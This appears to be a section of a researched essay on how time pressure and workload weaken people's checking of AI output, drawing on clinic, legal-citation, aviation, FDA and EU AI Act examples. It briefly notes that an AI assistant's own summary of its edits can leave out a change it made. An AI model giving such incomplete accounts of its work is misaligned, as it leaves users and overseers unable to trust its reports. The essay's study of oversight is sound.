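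Showing a source also helps most when it reveals a conflict with the AI's draft. If the doctor's screen shows "usual dose" in the draft beside "dose halved last week" in the record, the doctor can see the error in a second or two. An explanation of why the draft recommends the usual dose would take longer to read and might make the error more convincing.

When an AI assistant edits something such as a computer program or a contract, a short summary of the changes can save the user from rereading the whole document. A programmer who asked only for a new button will see at once that something is wrong if the summary lists a shorter login time limit. But a summary written by the model that made the changes can leave one out. Ordinary software that marks every altered line avoids this problem, though a long list of changes takes more time to read.

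Automatic tests can further cut the time users spend checking. An extreme example is the study by Khaitan and colleagues, whose mathematical proofs fill about 13,000 lines. A program called Lean checks every step, so readers have to check only that the statement it verified is the one they wanted to prove, and that any assumptions the proof relies on are acceptable.

That remaining check is necessary. Two of the model's answers solved the problems as written but not the ones that mathematicians had meant to ask, because the researchers had accidentally left out some conditions. Code can likewise pass its tests without doing what was intended, especially if the assistant wrote both, because both may contain the same misunderstanding. A programmer with five minutes may therefore catch more by reading what the tests require than by skimming the code.

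None of the experiments in this section used change summaries or automatic tests with hurried people. Both should help by lowering t in the inequality, but they could also lower d, the share of errors that a check catches, if people stop looking for anything the summary or the tests leave out. Researchers could measure this by planting errors, some that the tests catch and some that they miss, and varying how long people have to approve the work.

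## Whether the assistant, the user or the employer should act

Showing last week's note beside the assistant's draft reply makes a wrong dose easy to see, but a doctor with a full waiting room can still press "send" without looking. The assistant could require a check before sending, the doctor could adopt a personal rule of always checking, or the clinic could give the doctor fewer messages to answer.

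### Reasons for the assistant to respond to haste

People often don't know how carefully they are checking. The airline pilots tested by Mosier, Sethi and colleagues tended to be more confident when they had looked at less information, and the sonar operators in the sleep-loss study became more confident in their false alarms after a night awake. Ibrahim and colleagues note that several fields define overreliance as typically unintentional. People who don't realise that they have stopped checking have no reason to slow down, so someone or something else has to prompt them to do so.

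Hasty acceptance also harms people who had no say in it. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which lawyers cited fake cases and the court had to verify every citation itself. The court ordered the lawyers to pay more than $30,000 towards the other side's legal fees and fined each of them $15,000. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a law firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. These penalties shift some of the loss to the person who skipped the check. Shifting the loss is harder in medicine, where a patient who takes the wrong dose may never learn that an AI drafted the message.

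The earlier inequality shows when harm to others could justify an intervention. A self-interested user who bears a share s of the loss skips a check that is worthwhile overall whenever

s < λt / (p · d · L) < 1

In the first example, the middle term is 10 / 18, or about 0.56, so a user who bears less than 56% of the loss skips a check that would save time overall. If the assistant cuts the check from 10 minutes to 4, the term falls to 0.22, and users who bear between 22% and 56% of the loss now have reason to check. When the middle term is above 1, the check takes more time than it saves, even counting everyone's losses, and the assistant should not ask for it.

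For this purpose, λ has to be the value of a minute to everyone affected. An assistant can't tell from a clock whether a doctor is hurrying to reach a dying patient or to meet a manager's target.

The assistant can also intervene in the seconds before the user accepts a result, whereas a manager, a patient or a judge usually sees it afterwards. It can also use information that the user can't see, such as whether a citation came from a legal database or from the language model alone.

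### Objections and replies

A pharmacist who approves a dose in three seconds may have recognised at once that it was right. An assistant that asks the pharmacist to reconsider is second-guessing a competent adult, and it will often be mistaken. When careless acceptance is rare, most of the approvals that a detector flags as careless are false alarms.

User-set rules avoid much of this problem. On a quiet afternoon, the doctor could set the inbox to hold any message that mentions a dose until the patient's medication list has been on the screen. The assistant then enforces a judgement the doctor made when calmer. But the doctor can switch the rule off at six in the evening, as some programmers do with approval requests. Delaying the change until the next day would prevent that, but it would also keep a badly chosen rule in force during an emergency. People are also unlikely to set a rule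 if they overestimate how careful they are.

A more serious objection is that an assistant that slows down for hurried users withholds help from the people who gain most from it. In the larger alien-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure did much better with AI than without it. If an assistant hides its answer from someone in a hurry, that person may do worse than if they had accepted the answer.

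The assistant can avoid this by answering at once and adding a step only before actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo. The doctor's draft would appear immediately, and the software would interrupt only if the draft contradicted the record. Because the added step would depend on the stakes, busy users would get the same help as idle ones. This approach would still not suit actions that are dangerous both to get wrong and to delay, such as giving a drug during a cardiac arrest. The user then has almost no time to check, so the hospital has to establish beforehand that the software is reliable enough.

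Detecting haste also means recording how people work, and an employer could use those records to discipline them. A trigger based on stakes needs no information about the user. An assistant that measures reading speed could keep the data on the user's device, although workers would have to trust that it does. EU law already restricts some of the more intrusive methods.

The hardest objection to answer is that an assistant that catches some of the errors of overloaded staff makes it easier for their employer to overload them. Suppose a clinic's doctors answer 100 messages a day using an assistant's drafts, five of the drafts are wrong, and the doctors catch one of the errors. Prompts from the assistant raise that to three, so the number of errors reaching patients falls from four to two. If the clinic then doubles the number of messages, four errors a day reach patients again, even if the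 doctors check each draft as carefully as before.

Many users have no employer who could fix the problem. A lawyer with a one-person practice, a student and a patient reading about a symptom all set their own pace, or have it set by someone who doesn't supply the assistant. Better staffing can also take months to arrange, and doctors are sending drafts today. These are good reasons to build safeguards into the assistant, but they don't excuse an employer who leaves the workload alone because the safeguards exist.

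### Changing the work

Employers can make checking more likely without having to detect who is in a hurry. The best experimental support for reducing workload is still the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people who only had to monitor the automation caught its failures very efficiently. That suggests assigning some staff to check the assistant's output, with no other tasks while they do it.

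Hiring more staff is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, the number of code changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. To keep each reviewer's load the same, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had by the end. The study can't show whether the extra reviewers would have read the code more carefully, and hiring them would achieve little if the company then raised its target again.

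Protected review time, when a person has no other duties, lowers λ because the minutes have fewer other uses. If λ falls to 0.5, a 10-minute check counts as only 5 minutes to the user. A user who bears half of the loss expects the check to save 9 minutes, so a user who used to skip it will now do it.

Experiments suggest that extra time alone is not enough for everyone. When the advice came with the puzzle, Swaroop's participants accepted bad advice less often if they had no timer. But the essay writers with 20 extra minutes and a chatbot still read few of the original documents, and most people who saw a wrong answer in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed it even though they had no time limit. Protected time may work better if it comes with a specific task, such as comparing every dose in a draft with the record. The time also has to go to the outputs that matter most, because checking 100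 outputs for 10 minutes each would take almost 17 hours.

Another option is to ask for fewer approvals and make each one matter more. Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single requests, and the clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues accepted a larger share of reminders when they received fewer per visit. Neither comparison shows that cutting the number of requests makes people more careful, because the requests may also have differed in kind. Approving a whole plan at once also allows more damage if the user misses a problem, and the plan may not mention the dangerous step.

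Automatic checks can replace routine human ones where a program can settle the question. In Anthropic's approval study, an automated check stopped most of the dangerous commands that human testers usually let through. A program can also catch fake legal citations by looking up whether each case exists. It can't as easily establish that the case supports the lawyer's argument, so a person still has to read the case. A lawyer who sees that every citation has passed may wrongly assume that someone has checked the argument too.

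### Limits on duty hours

Aviation has long limited working hours, whether or not the pilot feels tired. Every member state of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, has some limit of this kind. The limits usually apply to the flight duty period, which runs from when the crew must report for work until the aircraft has parked with no further flight intended. US rules for passenger airlines also make both the airline and the pilot responsible. The airline may not assign a flight to a pilot who is too tired to fly safely, and the pilot may not accept it.

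A fixed limit makes sense partly because people are reluctant to report their own tiredness. In surveys of more than 6,000 European pilots between 2010 and 2012, 70–80% of fatigued pilots said they would not file a report or declare themselves unfit to fly, for fear of discipline or the judgement of colleagues. Office workers who have to ask for relief from reviewing AI output may be just as reluctant.

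An FAA study of 55 accidents involving human error from 1978 to 1999 found that the risk of an accident rose with the captain's time on duty. Pilots who had been on duty for 13 hours or more accounted for 5.62% of the accidents but about 1% of duty hours. In their first three hours on duty, pilots had 0.79 times as many accidents as their share of duty hours would predict.

However, 5.62% of 55 is only about three accidents, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Long duty periods may also be more common on days with delays or bad weather, which are themselves dangerous. The study supports the view that long duty is risky, but it doesn't compare accident rates before and after a limit, and it was not about trust in automation. Countries also differ in what they regulate. A survey of ten countries found twelve different factors in their rules, with each country regulating six on average.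 Many safety experts consider the limits inadequate because they take too little account of the body clock and accumulated lack of sleep.

An employer could limit the hours that someone spends approving AI output. The support for this is mainly general evidence that tiredness harms work, since experiments on sleep loss do not consistently show that tired people accept more wrong advice from automation. A limit could also make people hurry. If a doctor has 100 messages to answer, cutting the time for them from eight hours to six reduces the time per message from 4.8 minutes to 3.6. The employer would therefore need to reduce the amount of work to match the shorter hours.

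### The FDA on urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration treats lack of time as a reason to regulate software. US law exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 states that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet this criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time for such a review. The software's makers must therefore comply with medical device rules. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies how the agency reads the law.

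The FDA's guidance illustrates time-critical decisions with examples but sets no cutoff in minutes or hours. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it does intend to if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It makes the same distinction between software that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain and software that recommends one for acute back pain after an injury.

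The 2026 revision changed where this rule appears in the guidance more than it changed the rule's effect. C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) explains that the previous version excluded time-critical software under the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA town hall for industry, agency staff said that urgency now counts only under the fourth criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as cutting unnecessary rules.

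The FDA has relaxed its approach to another possible cause of automation bias, software that gives a single recommendation. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reports that the 2022 guidance warned that people may be more likely to accept a single recommendation uncritically than an option from a list. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Time-critical software is still excluded because it fails the fourth criterion.

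The FDA's guidance states without qualification that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, and cites only a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings in support. Experimental results are less consistent. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists abandoned correct judgements for wrong ones equally often with and without a ten-second limit, but hurried people accepted more bad advice in some of the alien-puzzle conditions. The FDA's rule doesn't depend on whether hurry makes clinicians readier to agree, because a recommendation's accuracy matters more when they have no time to check it.

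A larger gap is that the rule depends on how urgent the decision is, not on how busy the clinician is. Software that warns about drug interactions can be exempt, even though a doctor with a long queue may have only seconds to consider the warning. A clinic that halves the time for each patient can therefore remove the chance for independent review without changing how the FDA classifies its software.

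Some of the guidance would help such a doctor. It recommends showing the most relevant information first, leaving further detail available and avoiding "information overload". According to the guidance, developers may also need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. Testing users with a realistic queue of patients would show whether they can do this at work.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

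The current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system.

Warning people about over-reliance only partly prevents it. When Skitka told students about errors of omission and commission, they followed fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than two in five. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention time, workload or fatigue, so a system could give its overseer the means to understand and overrule every output while the employer allows only ten seconds to review each one.

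For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification may matter, because adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, where the pairs did not give independent verdicts.

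Article 26 sets out the employer's duties as a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". That support could reasonably include enough time. But *Article 26* preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. An employer might cite this freedom to resist a demand for more staff.

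Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could reduce this uncertainty by stating there how many cases one person can safely oversee in an hour. But neither article requires such a figure, and a provider that set a low one might lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

None of these duties apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among those uses and medical devices among the products, and says the first group's date was originally 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date, citing delays in preparing technical standards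 and in setting up national authorities. It also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Employers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but must take measures to support it.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has proposed moving responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. According to the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, subject to democratic review and approval. A hospital might then have to show that its doctors catch errors while working at their usual pace, instead of just naming a doctor responsible for catching them. This would address workload more directly than Article 14 does, but the review process would take too long for everyday uses such as drafting an email.

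### Lawyers who blamed the deadline

Courts generally hold lawyers responsible for what they file. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes a judge's account of an Indiana lawyer who blamed the errors in a brief mainly on a three-day deadline. Because of the deadline and a busy schedule, the lawyer had asked a paralegal to write the brief, and then "did not have time to carefully review" the draft.

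That explanation is a weak excuse, even if it was honest. Checking that a case exists might take two minutes, so a lawyer could check 20 citations in 40 minutes, a small part of three days. A lawyer who can't spare 40 minutes can ask the court for more time or cite fewer cases.

Such explanations are also poor evidence that deadlines cause unsafe reliance, because lawyers who face punishment have a reason to blame something else. Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* reviewed these cases and found many excuses that no judge considered credible. The most common was that the lawyer hadn't known anyone had used AI, and lawyers who said this often blamed a subordinate. Judges noted that lawyers could reduce or avoid a penalty by promptly admitting what had happened.

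Poor health has not been a complete defence either. Hearsay's *Senior Practitioner Referred to Regulator for Incorporating Fake AI Generated Decisions* reports an Australian immigration case from January 2025, *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*. Counsel for the lawyer at fault said the lawyer was near the end of a long career and had health problems that affected the work. Judge Skaros still referred the lawyer to the professional regulator.

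Some courts now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. ABA Journal describes a court that refused to award sanctions to the opposing side partly because its lawyers had not reported the fake citations and seemed not to have noticed them. In a Minnesota case, *Nuvola v. Wright*, the court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, and said the court should not be "the last line of defense". This adds another check, but opposing lawyers must then do work that the first lawyer skipped, possibly under a deadline of their own.

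Punishing individuals raises s, the share of the loss that they expect to bear, and should make them check more, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases they handle. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Judge Stacey Neumann in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations not only to take a course on generative AI but also to create "clear procedures" at the lawyer's firm. A firm could meet an order like that by having a second person look up every citation the day before filing. The check would then no longer depend on whether the author had time left, but the firm would have to finish its drafts a day earlier.
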